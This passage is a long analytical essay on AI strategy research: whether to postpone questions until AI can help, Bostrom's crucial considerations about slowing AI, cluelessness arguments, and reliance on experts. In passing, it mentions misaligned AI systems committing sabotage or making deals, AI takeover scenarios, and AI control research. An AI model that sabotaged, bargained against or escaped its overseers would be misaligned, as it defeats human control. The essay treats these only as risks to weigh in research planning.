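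The last cluster consists of basic concepts, such as whether to think of an AI system as a tool, an agent or something else. AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent good new ones, in which case the concepts people develop now would stay useful for longer. One reader doubted that this cluster deserves priority, since conceptual work is the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. Both views are plausible, and the second is a reason to fund this work in small amounts.

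People clearly can't leave the question of whether to slow frontier development until 2031, though it doesn't appear on the list under that name. Anthropic has already postponed a training run, and legislators are debating a pause.

### What to postpone

For issues that arise late, Vaintrob and colleagues would have researchers assume that a question can wait unless they have a specific reason to think it can't, which reverses the usual burden of proof. They would still have researchers work on part of almost every area now, as the table shows.

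| Area | Could wait | Worth studying now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI welfare | Which ways of deploying a model improve its welfare, and how companies should respond to different reports models give about themselves | When AI systems that matter morally might appear, which early decisions would stick, and what precautions to take meanwhile |
| Space governance | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Concepts for later work, support for some ideas, and a limited study of what might happen in the medium term |
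| Alignment of superintelligence | Plans that drop superintelligence into a world much like today's, and theories of agents whose intelligence grows towards a limit | Risks from earlier systems, systems safe enough to trust with later work, and the pressures that shape which systems companies build |
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker systems that could lead to good later rules |
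| Deals with AI systems | Which goals would make a misaligned system accept a deal instead of committing sabotage | Whether systems able to make deals will exist by the time people want to make them |

They would keep the question of timing in all these areas. If someone showed that large numbers of morally significant AI systems will exist by 2028, many of the questions in the middle column of the first row would become urgent.

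The argument also changes how people should use the three-factor formula. Vaintrob and colleagues say that past neglect isn't enough to justify work on a topic, because a funder should also count the hours researchers will spend on it before anyone needs the answer. In the earlier example, an hour's work on a question with only 100 hours behind it was worth 0.5 points. If researchers will spend another 10,000 hours on that question before anyone needs the answer, the same hour is worth about 0.005 points.

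### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, the philosopher who described a limit on AI's self-improvement loop, made the main objection in the comments. He agreed with the argument for any topic that is certain to receive more than 100 times as much work before people need the answer. But nobody is certain of that, and even moderate doubt greatly weakens the conclusion.

He simplifies by assuming that a late topic will get either that much extra work or no appreciable extra work. If p is the probability of a hundredfold increase, and that increase cuts the value of present work to 1%, then

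value of working now = value if nobody does the later work × [(1 − p) + p ÷ 100]

If p is 50%, the bracket is 0.505, so present work loses about half its value. If p is 90%, the bracket is 0.109, so it loses about 90%.

A factor of two often isn't enough to change which topic someone should work on. People differ greatly in how much they can contribute to different topics, and Ord thinks a person's best late topic will quite often be more than twice as good as their best early one. In that case, they should stay with the late topic despite the discount. On his view, timing is one factor among several and shouldn't rule a topic out.

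The same reasoning applies to how a whole field divides its effort. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that the value of one more hour is inversely proportional to the hours already spent. The best division then gives each topic effort in proportion to its value after the discount. If p is 50%, a late topic should get about 50% as much work as an equally important early one, so a field of 12 researchers would put eight on the early topic and four on the late one. If p is 90%, the late topic should get about 10% as much, so a field of 11 would split ten to one. Even the second split gives the late topic more work than the low-effort first attempt that Vaintrob and colleagues recommend.

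Ord wasn't sure how much his all-or-nothing assumption affects the result. One way to check is to add a middle case, so that no extra work, a tenfold increase and a hundredfold increase are equally likely. If the increases cut the value of present work to 10% and 1%, present work keeps about 37% of its value on average. Nearly all of this comes from the one-in-three chance of no extra work, so the chance of little or no extra work still matters most.

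### Planning for a world without AI help

Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but thought the discount might be the wrong way to see the problem. If present work on a late topic matters only when AI help fails to arrive, researchers should ask how much good they could do in worlds where that happens, which could be more or less than in an average world.

If the help fails to arrive because one company goes through an intelligence explosion in secret and ignores outside advice, a paper on how to share power afterwards would probably go unread. But if AI systems are bad at strategy and governments are desperate for guidance, the few papers people wrote without AI could be extremely influential. Suppose the chance of help is 50%. A paper that is three times as valuable in worlds without help as Ord assumes in his simple estimate is then worth about one and a half times the value he assumes,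 and one that is only a fifth as valuable is worth about a tenth of it.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the worlds without help look significantly worse, but he doesn't know in which group people have more influence. He adds that people may be able to move the world from one group to the other by making sure good strategy tools arrive in time. If the hundredfold capacity arrived one month earlier, the extra research would equal about eight years of the field's present output, though it would matter only if there were still decisions to inform.

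Ord agreed that conditioning on these worlds is technically correct, but he couldn't tell what difference it would make overall. He finds conditioning fairly easy within a project, since a researcher can write as if her readers will have no advanced AI to advise them, but harder when choosing between projects. He also agreed that making AI help more likely could be important, and thought this is easier to see if people treat it as uncertain whether that help will arrive.

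### Whether anyone can be 90% sure

The two also disagree about how high p can reasonably be. Cotton-Barratt thinks it can exceed 90%. In something like a technological singularity, he expects enormous progress in many areas, and some of the things people will want to do are far harder than others. He thinks it's a safe bet that somebody will have done good strategic research before the hardest projects begin, because by then it will have become very easy, even if people don't do it as soon as they can. Similarly, he argues, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon.

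Ord accepts that the chance of help from AI could reach 90% for some topics, though not many. Three problems could prevent that help. Outsiders might not have access to the best tools. People might need the analysis early, so that others have time to get used to the ideas. AI systems might also become excellent engineers well before they become good philosophers. If each problem has an independent 10% chance of preventing the help, the chance of getting it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. To reach 90%, each problem would have to be less than about 3.5% likely. The problems may tend to occur together, which would raise the chance of help above 73%.

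The Moon example suits Cotton-Barratt's argument because the journey came long after the gains in research capacity. Nuclear weapons fit it less well. The world had far more scholars in 1945 than in 1745, but hardly any had thought about nuclear strategy when the first bombs fell, partly because the project was secret. An intelligence explosion inside a company could be more like the nuclear case than the Moon landing. OpenAI and Anthropic have already restricted access to some of their strongest models.

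Cotton-Barratt's high figure therefore seems reasonable for dividing up galaxies, which nobody will be able to do for a long time, but much too high for anything a single company might decide during an intelligence explosion. AI welfare and the alignment of superintelligence probably include some questions that can wait and some that can't.

Part of the disagreement is about which assumption to start from. Cotton-Barratt takes timely AI help as the default, because the tools are obvious to build and people will want them, and then considers how things might turn out differently. He wouldn't rely on the default entirely. Ord gives it less weight, and also argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be sure when AI will begin to transform the world, because there isn't enough evidence to tell. Doubt about dates makes it harder to be confident that the help will come before the decisions,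 but it doesn't by itself lower p, since the decisions might come later too.

### Slow preparation and early rules

Strategy consists almost entirely of thinking, so AI could speed it up more than most work. Another commenter warned that other preparations, such as monitoring and defences against biological threats, have delays that thinking can't remove. If a network for detecting new pathogens takes four years to build and people will need it in five, someone has to decide to build it within one year, and even an excellent AI analysis in the fourth year would be too late. The deadline for an answer is therefore the date people need the result minus the time it takes to build.

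Vaintrob and colleagues make an exception for the question of how beings of vastly different size and ability could live together well. The answer may not matter until much later, but finding it could be slow because it could require new theory developed in many steps, each dependent on the one before. Extra researchers help less with such work than with work they can divide up.

A third commenter, who liked the argument overall, thought it undervalued present work on AI welfare. Companies are beginning to form habits about how to treat AI systems, and a bad habit could be hard to change once products, laws and public opinion depend on it. Researchers might be able to prevent one with little effort now, or even establish a good one. The commenter also expected the public to take up the subject soon, perhaps for misleading reasons, and thought that people who joined the discussion early could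 improve it. Vaintrob and colleagues already want to know which decisions about AI welfare will be hard to reverse, so the disagreement is mostly about how much of the work concerns such decisions.

80,000 Hours thinks it is unwise to count on AI automating macrostrategy soon, or doing it well, because AI progress is so uneven. If AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, strategy could be among the last things it learns. 80,000 Hours adds that people could suddenly face risks that now seem speculative. Its recommendation, which is close to the result of Ord's arithmetic, is that some researchers look far ahead while most work on more urgent problems.

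People also have a reason to work on questions they intend to hand over to AI. The commenter on AI welfare compared handing over a question to hiring, which is easier for someone who knows how to do the job. A researcher who has never tried to answer a question about space governance may not be able to tell a good AI answer from one that only sounds good. Vaintrob and colleagues similarly fear that early systems could bury researchers in plausible but worthless text. This argument supports enough practice to judge the results, which is much less than a full attempt at an answer.

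The same commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy at all, or just try very hard to make the handover to AI go well. The two might be nearly the same, since good human research could serve as training data.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a funder can pay one researcher for a year. The researcher could study how companies should respond when AI models report on their own welfare, one of the questions that could wait. Or she could study which checks and balances will fail as governments automate their work. The figures below are invented.

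A year of work on the welfare reports is worth 12 points if nobody does the work later. A year on checks and balances is worth 5, and later work can't replace it because the decisions come too soon. If the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that work on the welfare reports will increase a hundredfold in time, a year on them now is worth 12 × 0.505, or about 6.1 points, and she should still choose it. At 90%, it is worth 1.3, and she should choose checks and balances. The two options are worth the same at about 59%.

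Those figures assume that the research is just as useful in worlds without AI help. If companies in those worlds tend to ignore outside research, so that the year is worth only 6 points there, its value at 50% falls to about 3.1, and checks and balances becomes the better choice.

She could also split the question. Companies may soon have to decide whether to train models to deny having feelings, and that choice could be hard to undo because the training would make it harder to learn anything from what later models say. Suppose work on this part takes three months and is worth 3 of the 12 points, whatever AI systems can do later. If the chance that AI help arrives in time is 90%, the remaining nine months on welfare reports would add only about 1 point. Her best option is then to fund the three urgent months and move the researcher to checks and balances for the rest of the year, which gives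 3 + 3.75 = 6.75 points. At 50%, if the research is equally useful with or without AI help, a full year on the welfare reports is still slightly better, at about 7.5 points. The first three months are worth funding at either figure, but whether to fund the other nine depends on how likely she thinks the help is to arrive in time.

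## Considerations that reverse a conclusion, and outcomes nobody has thought of

The funder in the last example knew her options and had rough figures for each. But people who work on AI strategy keep finding arguments they had left out of their figures, some of which reverse the decision. Bostrom compares this to a hiker who carefully works out her direction and how much water she can pour away to lighten her pack, then notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so her careful calculations were useless.

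Someone who discovers a crucial consideration is in the hiker's position. For a person with a fixed final aim, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing a high-level subgoal, such as slowing AI development. Bostrom calls an intriguing idea a "crucial consideration component" if it changes nothing by itself but might when combined with another.

### Chains of reversals

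Bostrom uses the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations that point in opposite directions. One of his examples is whether to give more funding to nanotechnology, which could benefit medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. But armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps nobody should fund it. If the technology is possible, though, someone will almost certainly build it, and it would be better if responsible people did. That favours funding again, unless responsible people are already ahead, in which case more money would only give them less time to prepare.

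The next step comes from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Serious preparation will begin only once a huge project is under way. A project that starts earlier takes longer because it starts from less advanced technology, so launching it at once would give people the most time to prepare. But if superintelligence came first, it could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology wouldn't reduce the dangers of superintelligence. So nanotechnology should come later, and extra funding looks bad. Even so, a small group shouldn't oppose the funding, because its opposition would barely affect the national budget but would annoy the scientists it hopes to influence.

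Bostrom calls the technology "X-Tech" in his slides because the same reasoning can apply to other technologies. The table below applies it to slowing AI development. Steps 1 to 5 and step 9 use his arguments, some about AI and some about nanotechnology. Step 6 uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, step 7 Hodak's objection to a ban, step 8 a warning from Chan and colleagues, and step 10 Axios' report about people inside the AI companies.

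| Step | Argument | Why the verdict changes | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AI could bring new medicines and clean energy | A delay would postpone the benefits | Don't slow |
| 2 | AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and people need time to prepare | A catastrophe would cost far more than a delay | Slow |
| 3 | If responsible developers hold back, irresponsible ones will take over | Slowing would no longer make AI safer | Don't slow |
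| 4 | A developer with a long lead can slow down at the end and stay ahead | Slowing would no longer give the lead away | Slow, but late |
| 5 | Superintelligence could remove the dangers of other technologies | A delay would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer | Don't slow |
| 6 | An intelligence explosion could pack a century of new technology into a few years | People would have to face many new dangers in a hurry | Slow |
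| 7 | A ban on training would take an extensive surveillance state | Slowing by law would create a danger of its own | Don't slow by law |
| 8 | An intelligence explosion could give one company or state decisive power | Carrying on could also end in tyranny | Slow |
| 9 | Opponents of a technology make enemies of its scientists | Campaigners would lose influence over safety | Don't campaign |
| 10 | Many people at AI companies want someone to slow the whole race | Campaigners would have allies among the scientists | Campaign |

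The conclusion keeps reversing partly because of the order in which the arguments appear. A reader could instead sort the same ten arguments into five on each side and compare the two sides once. A later argument also reverses the conclusion only for someone who thinks it outweighs everything on the other side. For example, the surveillance argument shouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks inspectors could enforce a cap on the largest training runs without watching everyone.

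Some steps depend on facts that people can check. Bostrom wanted the leading project to be many years ahead, so that it would have time to add safety measures at the end. McGuire put the American lead over Chinese companies at seven months, so someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning could still reject the conclusion at step 4. The last two steps affect only whether to campaign, not whether slower development would be better.

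A harder problem is that nobody knows how many considerations are still missing. Bostrom asks how much reason people have to trust the conclusion they happen to hold when they run out of ideas. He expects long chains of considerations that reverse the conclusion mostly in reasoning about the whole future, partly because people have so little experience of it. The goal is also hard to understand, for instance if the universe is infinite. Humanity may also be approaching a turning point that it can barely make out, and people have only recently developed some of the concepts they need to think about it.

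### Complex cluelessness

People can often choose well without knowing what will happen. A gambler who bets on a fair die doesn't know what she will roll, but she knows that each number is equally likely. Under this ordinary kind of uncertainty, she can calculate the expected value of each bet.

Chance effects on the distant future may be just as manageable. A driver who stops for a pedestrian delays the cars behind her. Some of the people in them may then have different children, one of whom could grow up to be a dictator. But she has no more reason to expect that stopping will lead to a dictator's birth than that it will prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

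The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In 2016 she contrasted it with complex cluelessness, which someone faces when choosing between two acts under three conditions:

1. She has reasons to expect that the first act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better.
2. She also has reasons to expect that the second act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better.
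3. It is unclear how she should weigh these reasons against each other.

Slowing AI plausibly meets all three conditions. Extra time tends to help safety research, but restraint tends to help less careful rivals. Both effects are systematic, unlike the driver's effect on who gets born, and there is no agreed way to compare them.

Even a trivial act can raise the problem. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that staff no longer have to type in every address. The list saves everyone a little time, but its main long-run effect might be to speed up AI slightly, in which case she may have made the world worse in expectation.

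### Unawareness and the case for suspending judgement

Unawareness means not having thought of some of the outcomes that matter. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. They would probably never have thought of hastening the scientific revolution, which is different from considering it and giving it too low a probability.

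DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, condenses into three premises an argument he had made at length in 2025. He also counts as unawareness the case where people have thought of an outcome only in outline. "AI takes over", for example, covers a huge range of possible worlds, some far better than others. His argument is about impartial concern for all consequences, which counts everyone an act affects, however distant in space or time. The premises are:

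1. To prefer one act on these grounds, a person must have reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could weigh up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that a rule of thumb favours it.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no reason to expect that this idealised self would rank either act higher, or rank them as equal. She shouldn't invent exact expected values or always force herself to guess.
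3. Because of unawareness, everyone's understanding is that coarse for any two acts.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other. People should suspend judgement about which acts are impartially better, which is different from thinking that all acts are equally good.

The conclusion doesn't affect other reasons for action. DiGiovanni mentions honesty and compassion, and people can still care for those they love. A minister who wants to protect her country's citizens may have good reason to slow AI down, even if she can't tell what that would do to the universe over a billion years. But the argument directly challenges macrostrategy, since much of that work justifies its advice by the effects on humanity's whole future.

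Only the third premise needs evidence about the world. Unawareness can't always defeat judgement, because people don't worry that a sandwich will kill them through some mechanism they haven't imagined. DiGiovanni points out that they understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely. They have neither kind of evidence about the far future.

People have a discouraging record of anticipating considerations that reverse their conclusions. Early campaigners who warned about advanced AI may have inspired people to found the companies now building it. Faster technological progress looked good for centuries, then looked bad to people who worried about AI, and some economists have since argued that faster growth could lower the total risk. The considerations people notice are also a biased sample, because they depend on who talks to whom and which ideas seem interesting.

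DiGiovanni's worked example is research on AI control, which tries to stop a possibly misaligned system from doing harm. In one version, the research lowers the chance that AI permanently takes over by 2 percentage points. Of these, 1 point goes to a future run by benevolent people, 0.1 to one run by malevolent people, and 0.9 to everything else. He values these four futures at 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0. The net effect is

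−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122, so the research does harm. The sign changes when that future is worth 1.42. He calls the figures wild guesses, and many people would refuse to rate an AI takeover more than three times as good as a future run by benevolent people. But the result also goes from +0.0005 to −0.0045 in another pair of his examples, where every future keeps its value and only the research's effects on their probabilities change.

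### A range instead of a number

The adviser's choice between slowing and continuing shows how imprecision affects a decision. If p is her credence that alignment is hard, slowing is worth 75 − 5p and continuing is worth 90 − 50p, so the advantage of slowing is 45p − 15.

Suppose her evidence supports any credence from 0.2 to 0.6, and choosing an exact figure would be arbitrary. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. The advantage of slowing down then ranges from −6 to +12. DiGiovanni's rule is that one policy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every credence in the range, so these two policies are incomparable. If her range were 0.4 to 0.6, the advantage would run from +3 to +12, and she should slow down even though her credence is still imprecise.

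Being unable to compare two policies is different from finding them equally good. At a credence of exactly one third, the policies tie, and a one-point bonus for slowing would make slowing better. With the wider range, the same bonus only changes the advantage to between −5 and +13, so she still can't compare them.

So far she doubts only which of two known cases is true. Now suppose she is sure of a credence of 0.6, but accepts a 15% chance that the true case is one nobody has put in the table. In such an unlisted case, slowing could be up to 100 points better or worse than continuing. The overall advantage of slowing is then 0.85 × 12, plus or minus 15, or between −4.8 and +25.2 points. If the chance of an unlisted case were 10%, slowing would be better by at least 0.8 points. These invented figures show that some unawareness needn't prevent a decision. DiGiovanni has to show that there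 is a lot of it, and that people can't average over it.

### Acting on a best guess

Many critics think people can average over this uncertainty. They argue that people have to choose something, so they may as well choose what looks best. DiGiovanni agrees that people must choose, but doesn't think this gives them an impartial reason for their choice. Once impartial concern stops giving guidance, they can decide for other reasons.

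A better reply is that the unknown effects should cancel out in expectation, as the driver's did, because nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that this balance fails once someone discovers a new effect. Suppose someone who favors slowing AI learns of a new way pauses can backfire. She might expect more bad news like it, or think she has now found the worst of it. These reasons point in opposite directions, and she has no grounds for treating them as exactly equal.

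He tests this intuition with an open letter in favour of a pause, which had nearly 34,000 signatures. If someone exactly undecided about a pause learned that the letter had 40,000 signatures instead, and this was more than she expected, the news should tip her in favour. But he thinks someone with a lot of conflicting evidence should often remain undecided. One critic replied that he would have learned something from the extra 6,000 signatures. The critic said his view might still waver, but only because it would move more each time he thought about the question further than it did because of the signatures.

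That critic wrote for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an August event of essays and discussion about DiGiovanni's argument. He objected that the argument would also rule out judgments people reasonably make. People judge a sandwich safe to eat without being able to list every way it might kill them, and geopolitical forecasters give useful exact probabilities for events whose causes they can't list. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. Predictability falls gradually from dice to elections to the far future, and he saw no principled place to draw a line.

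DiGiovanni draws the line where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. Forecasters have a good record on events that are mostly variations on familiar ones, but he doubts that their skill extends to a civilisation with superintelligence. Both sides have a point, because strategy involves fairly ordinary forecasts, such as whether Chinese companies would catch up during an American pause, as well as questions unlike familiar events, such as whether the world that follows would be better over a million years.

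Economists and philosophers also object to incomparable options with an argument called the money pump. Suppose the adviser has a plan for slowing that comes with a one-point bonus. She finds slowing incomparable with continuing, with or without the bonus, so she might swap her plan for continuing, and then swap that for slowing without the bonus, losing a point for nothing. DiGiovanni answers that she can see this coming and refuse the second swap without going against any of her preferences. To rule this out, the critic has to assume that she must ignore her past choices, which DiGiovanni finds much less plausible than his own first premise.

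Two of the prize-winning essays accepted imprecise credences but still tried to get guidance from them. One pointed out that even his strict rule can exclude some policies. Suppose a half-hearted slowdown is worth 50 if alignment is hard and 82 if it is easy. With credences from 0.2 to 0.6, it is incomparable with both slowing and continuing. But tossing a coin to choose between slowing and continuing is worth 55 if alignment is hard and 82.5 if it is easy, so it beats the half-hearted slowdown at any credence. This shows that impartial concern can justify some preferences. One of the three judges liked the argument but gave the surviving policies little weight, because each may look terrible under other credences in the range.

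Another winner proposed that preferences come in degrees, since under the strict rule a single extreme credence can make comparison impossible. The essay's example formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two policies' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Slowing is worth 72 to 74 and continuing 60 to 80, so the degree of preference for slowing is (73 − 70) ÷ (1 + 10), or about 0.27.

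But nobody can say exactly where such ranges end. If the adviser's credences run from 0.1 to 0.5 instead, the result is about −0.14 and favours continuing. DiGiovanni likewise objects that weights within a range are as arbitrary as a single number. He was one of the three judges, none of whom changed his mind significantly. Since he was judging criticism of his own argument, this is not very strong evidence that the criticism fails.

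### Robust strategies and open options

Someone who can't tell which policy is best can look for one that does reasonably well whatever the truth is. The hedge in the first section, keeping the present pace while building the ability to slow later, was worth 90 points whether slowing helps or backfires. If the credence that slowing helps could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, slowing now and continuing can't be ranked against each other, but the hedge beats both by at least 2.5 points throughout that range.

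Bostrom similarly suggests two partial remedies: not acting hastily, especially in ways that people can't undo, and building civilisation's ability to deliberate wisely. History offers some support for this. An altruist in 1800 couldn't have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons, but she could have promoted peace, careful thought and better institutions, and most of that would probably look good today.

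DiGiovanni thinks such strategies must aim for a good outcome and actually lead to it without doing greater damage on the way. Someone who helps the United States win the AI race might strengthen liberal democracy but do harm overall by making a misaligned system more likely. Similarly, building the ability to slow AI down could create a power that a later government abuses. If these harms are possible, the 90s in the table are also guesses.

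He gives the same answer about leaving decisions to better-informed successors. They may not share our values, and some damage may be irreversible by the time they know how to repair it. He argues that even saving money for them could backfire if other people followed the example and held back from something urgent that would have done a lot of good. The altruist in 1800 was influencing two more centuries of human life on one planet, so her success isn't much evidence about what would help a civilisation of superintelligent machines.

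These answers are strongest against people who call a strategy robust without saying what it is robust against. They are less convincing against the hedge itself if its supporters care mainly about the next few decades, because supporters can check over that period whether the ability to slow down still exists and who controls it.

### Setting aside the effects nobody can weigh

Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, has explored a different response, called bracketing. A donor who buys mosquito nets knows that they save lives in the next few years, but she has no idea whether they make an existential catastrophe more or less likely. Clifton suggests that the effects she can't weigh give her no reason either way, while the lives saved give her a reason to donate, so she should donate. He doesn't claim that the unknown effects cancel out.

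Bracketing appeals to common sense, but accepting it would change what many people in this field work on. DiGiovanni thinks anyone who accepts it should arguably prioritize near-term causes. Someone deciding whether to slow AI might then compare the effects on jobs and medical research over the next few years, without considering humanity's long-run survival.

His main objection is that people can divide up the effects in many ways. The donor could equally start from a possible future with an astronomical number of happy lives, and be confident that her donation makes that future less likely. If she brackets all the other effects, she should keep her money. Unless one way of dividing the effects is better in principle, the conclusion depends on which effects she starts with. He also thinks the bracketed effects still matter, even if she can't tell which act they favour.

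One winner of the 2026 competition answered that the right division is by individual person. On this view, an act is preferable if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, ignoring anyone for whom the balance is unclear. This fits the idea that altruism is about particular lives rather than an abstract total. But the judges doubted that it would give much guidance in practice. Almost any large policy is probably good for some future people and bad for others, so we would still have to weigh them against each other.

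Another essay argued that people who will exist, whoever they turn out to be, have a claim not to suffer grave harm, but that nobody wrongs a merely possible person by not creating them. It concluded that no number of extra happy lives can outweigh those claims. The distinction between people who will exist and merely possible people doesn't depend on what anyone happens to know, so it isn't a convenient way to escape cluelessness. DiGiovanni had already said that such approaches either leave out some beings without good reason or fail to guide action.

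The essay's guidance is clearest where people understand how the harm comes about, as with severe climate change. Under its view, a company shouldn't release a system that it has good evidence will kill people. The essay doesn't settle whether to slow the whole industry, because either slowing it or not slowing it could gravely harm people who will exist. Its author accepts that the view leaves much of the cluelessness unresolved, and that it implies a gentle, voluntary extinction would wrong nobody.

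### What follows for research

If a few missing arguments could reverse the verdict on slowing AI, looking for them seems an obvious priority, and Bostrom lists more analysis among his remedies. The adviser's figures support him as long as her table is complete. If she puts the probability that alignment is hard anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, learning whether it is hard is worth 6 to 12 points to her when she would otherwise slow down, and 6 to 18 when she would otherwise continue. She can't say which policy is better, but she can be confident that a free and perfect answer would improve her decision.

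That confidence doesn't extend to searching for unlisted cases. Other people may read the research and use it badly, as perhaps happened with the early warnings about AI. The research can also draw the adviser's attention to a worse plan than the one she would otherwise have followed. Even a successful search might give her a policy that clearly does good but isn't clearly better than her original one. So if DiGiovanni's argument is right, the impartial value of looking for new considerations is as indeterminate as the value of slowing AI.

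But that conclusion gives nobody a reason to stop doing research. People can still value it because they want to make honest decisions or protect those they care about. Few people will be certain that the argument is right, and what they should do depends on where they think it fails. DiGiovanni points out that those who accept bracketing have a reason to turn to near-term problems. Those who trust best guesses should include even strange considerations in their estimates. Those who think only cautious steps escape the argument should save resources and wait. Finding out which of them is right could redirect a large part of the field.

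Researchers could also study how much unawareness worsens forecasts. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations at different rates, to see which methods still work when such discoveries are common. Another 2026 essay modelled an estimate that changes as new considerations arrive. If reversals become rare enough, people can grow confident about which act is better, at least within their own model.

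Until then, Bostrom recommends reacting less to each new argument than it seems to justify. Suppose an argument appears to change the advantage of slowing down from +12 to −6, but people have later rejected half of such arguments and returned to their earlier estimates. The advantage should then fall only to about +3, and the adviser should still recommend slowing down. To estimate the fraction of rejected arguments in AI strategy, researchers would need a dated record of the arguments that changed their minds and how long each change lasted.

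## Whether one expert can settle these questions

A government deciding whether to slow AI development could look for the best-informed person in the field and follow her advice. Many people would call this foolish because they think the question is beyond any one person. They could mean that she can't find the answer, can't check it, can't convince others of it, or has no right to decide for them.

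She could have any one of these problems without the others. She might reason her way to the right answer but have no way to test it. If she could test it, she might still fail to persuade a rival government that distrusts her. Even if she persuaded nearly everyone that a slowdown would lower the risk of extinction, she would have no right to decide how much risk of tyranny they should accept in return. Better data can help people check an answer without giving anyone the authority to impose it.

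### Results that no single author can verify

Scientists rely all the time on results they can't check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles, whose report had 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then analysed the data, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. If the other groups worked at a similar rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years.

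Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. Many people who co-write such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or only the community as a whole knows them.

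People can settle a question that is too big for one person to answer or check. The physicists managed it because somebody could vouch for each part of the work and other teams could repeat the measurement. One author expected another group to have a considerably better method within three years.

Hardwig points out that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A minister may trust an adviser, who trusts an economist, who trusts an engineer's measurements of a chip. If the chain ends with a philosopher's hunch about the next million years, the minister has no better grounds for belief than the philosopher.

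He thinks laypeople should usually defer to experts because their own casual judgment would be worse. But he says that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson has to either suspend judgment or form a belief on a basis she admits isn't rational. His case for deferring also assumes that long study improves people's answers, which is clearly true in particle physics. In AI strategy, there are five reasons to doubt that study improves one person's answers enough to settle these questions.

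### The questions span too many fields

Deciding whether to slow AI requires knowledge of machine learning, chip manufacturing, economics, international relations and ethics. If each takes five years to learn properly, one person will need 25 years to learn them all, and the AI systems they studied first will be obsolete by then.

Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, explains why this problem tends to get worse. As knowledge grows, people have more to learn before they can add to it. They can study for longer, which leaves less time for discoveries, or specialise, which makes them depend on others. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only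 person in the world who did.

Jones found signs of this burden in American patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by the end of the century, and it rose in all 36 areas of technology he examined. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields, and their average age at first invention rose by about eight months per decade. Cheaper communication could explain some of the growth in teams, but it wouldn't explain why inventors start later.

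The best reply is that a strategist can stay short of the frontier in each field and still know enough to combine what specialists tell her. Breadth may help with that. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues call scientists generalists if no field accounts for half or more of their papers. The share of generalists fell from 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s. But teams of generalists were 31% more likely than teams of specialists from different fields to write highly disruptive papers, which later researchers tend to cite without citing the work those papers built on.

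That is a good argument for hiring generalists, but a disruptive paper can be wrong, and the comparison was between teams. The average scientist in the data had published in four of 292 fields. A generalist who combines the work of specialists might well find an answer, but like most of the 99 physicists, she would have to trust other people to do much of the checking.

### The long run gives too little feedback

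Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how expert intuition fails. He wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Gary Klein, who had spent much of his own career showing how well it can work. They set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They say that people develop skilled intuition only when the situation contains reliable cues to what will happen and they get enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

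Experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, because buildings tend to show signs before they collapse and commanders see a lot of fires. Stock traders get plenty of practice, but if a public cue reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". They ask readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how.

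Someone working on AI strategy has few known cues to judge by and little chance to learn more. Humanity has never developed superintelligence before, and by the time she learns how it went, her advice will be no use. Kahneman and Klein found that people can feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one, so she can't rely on her confidence either.

Feedback can also be misleading. A doctor in the early twentieth century reportedly seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. A strategist who keeps telling her government that an AI race is inevitable might similarly help cause one, then take it as evidence that she was right.

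The first of two good replies is that these conditions apply to intuition, and people can also calculate. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries before anyone can check the predictions. But they use well-tested laws, whereas models of an intelligence explosion depend on disputed numbers.

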